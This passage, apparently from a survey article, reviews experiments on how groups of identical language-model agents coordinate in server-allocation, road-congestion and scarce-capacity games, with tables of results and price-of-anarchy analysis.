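The same researchers then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1, with no instruction on how to use it. In one version, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other, each saw a different number. Both versions used exactly the same set of prompts overall and differed only in how the prompts were divided among the groups. The table gives the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight.

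| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to A when group members shared a number and 158 when they did not, so sharing a number barely changed how often the agents chose each server. It did change whether members of the same group chose differently. In an earlier test, Sol never went to B with a number below 0.7 and usually did with a higher one. A shared high number could therefore send most of a group to B, where only two jobs can finish.

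Numbers alone did not help Haiku, which also needed a rule for using them. When the instructions told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and all others to choose A, Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. The total fell short of eight because the number of agents below 0.22 varied from group to group. A looser rule, which let the other agents choose freely, raised Haiku's total but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of Luna's free agents also chose B.

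Crowding one server does not always waste work. If n jobs remain, the servers can complete a and b jobs per round, and h rounds are left, then sending everything to A wastes

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

jobs. This is 8 − 6 = 2 in the main test. It drops to zero if only six jobs remain, or if there is a second round in which to finish the rest. Haiku's results matched the formula exactly in every case that the researchers tried. The size of the loss therefore depends on the setting they chose, in which there was slightly more work than capacity and no second chance.

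Other experiments with identical agents fit this pattern. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that two copies of a model do well in games that reward choosing the same action and badly in games that reward choosing different ones. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), telling agents that their partner was a copy of themselves made them coordinate worse.

It is less clear whether reasoning about the other agents helps. *DPBench* (2026) uses a classic puzzle in which each agent needs two tools, each shared with a neighbour, so if everyone grabs one tool at once, they all get stuck. Five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents got stuck in 90 percent of runs with the default instructions, in 5 percent when told to reason about what the others would do, and in none when told to vary their timing or to follow an order based on their position. But *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that predicting an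 identical agent does not break a tie, because the prediction contains the same tie. The tasks may explain the difference, since one agent that hesitates is enough to keep the group from getting stuck, whereas dividing up targets requires every agent to pick a different one.

### Two roads and a warning

Repetition gives agents a chance to notice that they are all doing the same thing, but it does not always help. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini each chose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. A road used by n of the 50 drivers takes 20 + 80n/50 minutes. If 25 drivers use each road, every trip takes 60 minutes, and a driver who switched would need 61.6. An even split is therefore an equilibrium, and it also minimises total travel time.

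Each agent saw its own road and travel time for the last five days. The four versions of the experiment differed in the message that all the agents received each morning.

| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 |

Without the warning, nearly everyone left the crowded road each day and crowded the other one instead. With the warning, about 96 percent of the agents stayed on the same road, and most of the reasons they gave mentioned that other drivers would switch. The warning prevented the crowding it predicted on the empty road because it kept drivers away. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the crowded road needs 95.2 minutes and could cut this to 26.4 by switching alone. None of the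 ten groups escaped this pattern in 100 days.

Trips were shorter when only some of the agents got a warning than when all or none did, and the warned agents behaved differently from the rest. In groups of 20, trips took 71 minutes when everyone saw yesterday's times and nobody got the warning, 65 when 5 agents got the warning instead of those times, and 95 when all 20 did.

People did not have this problem. In twelve groups of 20 people, trips averaged 62 minutes with either yesterday's times or the warning. Some people consistently took the road that the tip recommended and others avoided it, so their habits roughly cancelled out. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to use the road that the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

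Group performance depended heavily on the model. The warning added only 3 to 5 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini was allowed to reason before choosing, its trips under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But GPT-6 Luna, with its default reasoning, got stuck on one road even with the tip alone and averaged 92 minutes. The instructions in every version asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to avoid the recommended road.

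### What the price of anarchy leaves out

In both games, every equilibrium without randomising is also a joint optimum.

| Game | Joint optimum | Equilibrium without randomising | What the agents did | Optimum compared with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine agents, two servers | 8 jobs | 8 jobs | 6 jobs | 1.33 |
| Fifty agents, two roads, with warning | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 95 minutes | 1.58 |

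A central authority that assigned agents to servers could raise output by a third, and one that assigned drivers to roads could cut travel time by more than a third. The price of anarchy is 1 when agents don't randomise, but that ratio applies only to agents that have reached an equilibrium, and these agents had not.

Randomised equilibria also fall short of the joint optimum. Every driver tossing a coin is an equilibrium, and the average trip then takes 60.8 minutes. The server game is a valid utility game, so any equilibrium completes at least four jobs, half the optimum. Some Sol groups that shared a number completed only two or three.

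The no-regret limits also do not apply, because a driver who spent 100 days on the crowded road would have done far better by always taking the other road.

The loss in these games therefore can't be attributed to selfishness. Colluding would help mainly by settling who goes where. Unlike users in the shared-resource game, the agents would have no reason to break the agreement afterwards.

### Scarce capacity and more sophisticated agents

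*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tests whether better agents coordinate better. In each round, seven agents decide whether to use a resource that can serve between one and six of them. If demand is within capacity, agents that used the resource score +1 and those that held back score −1. If demand exceeds capacity, the scores are reversed. The agents run on small language models, which predict the next number in the record of recent demand. Each agent's chance of using the resource then depends on the capacity and on its tendency to follow or oppose the prediction.

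Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, identical agents each use the resource with probability capacity/7. The others add trial-and-error learning, a mixture of models, or both, and the most elaborate also lets agents form groups with others that behave alike. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the simplest population overloaded the resource least often. Above that, the two most elaborate populations did best and almost never overloaded it.

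Groups of AI agents fall short of the joint optimum when more agents act together than the resource can serve. The most elaborate population usually split into two groups of three and one agent acting alone. A group of three overloads a resource that can serve only one or two agents, but fits within a capacity of four. With a capacity of one, seven independent agents that each try with probability 1/7 overload the resource in 26 percent of rounds, while the most elaborate population did so in 91.5 percent.

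The comparison is slightly unfair to the elaborate agents, because the simplest ones have the right probability built in. A real designer might not know the capacity and the number of agents, both of which are needed to choose that probability.

Johnson also reports that some agents did well while the system failed, winning 84 percent of rounds at a capacity of one. An agent wins an overloaded round by staying out, and only 8.5 percent of rounds were not overloaded, so at least about nine in ten of those wins came from staying out.

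The scoring also makes it unclear what counts as a failure. With a capacity of one, a single user gives the seven agents a joint payoff of 1 − 6 = −5, while two users, which is an overload, give 5 − 2 = 3. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the second is the joint optimum. The agents therefore maximize their joint payoff by slightly overloading the system, which the operators of a hospital network or a charging station would want to avoid. This experiment measures harm to the system, and some of that harm would remain even if the agents colluded perfectly.

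Johnson's models have at most 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, because the study concerns devices that run their own models without an internet connection. The grouping mechanism was also built into the program, so the results do not show that agents would form such groups by themselves. Larger models do not necessarily avoid the problem. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), language-model agents requested units of a fixed capacity and often did worse than if they had tossed coins. The more capable agents overloaded the system more often.
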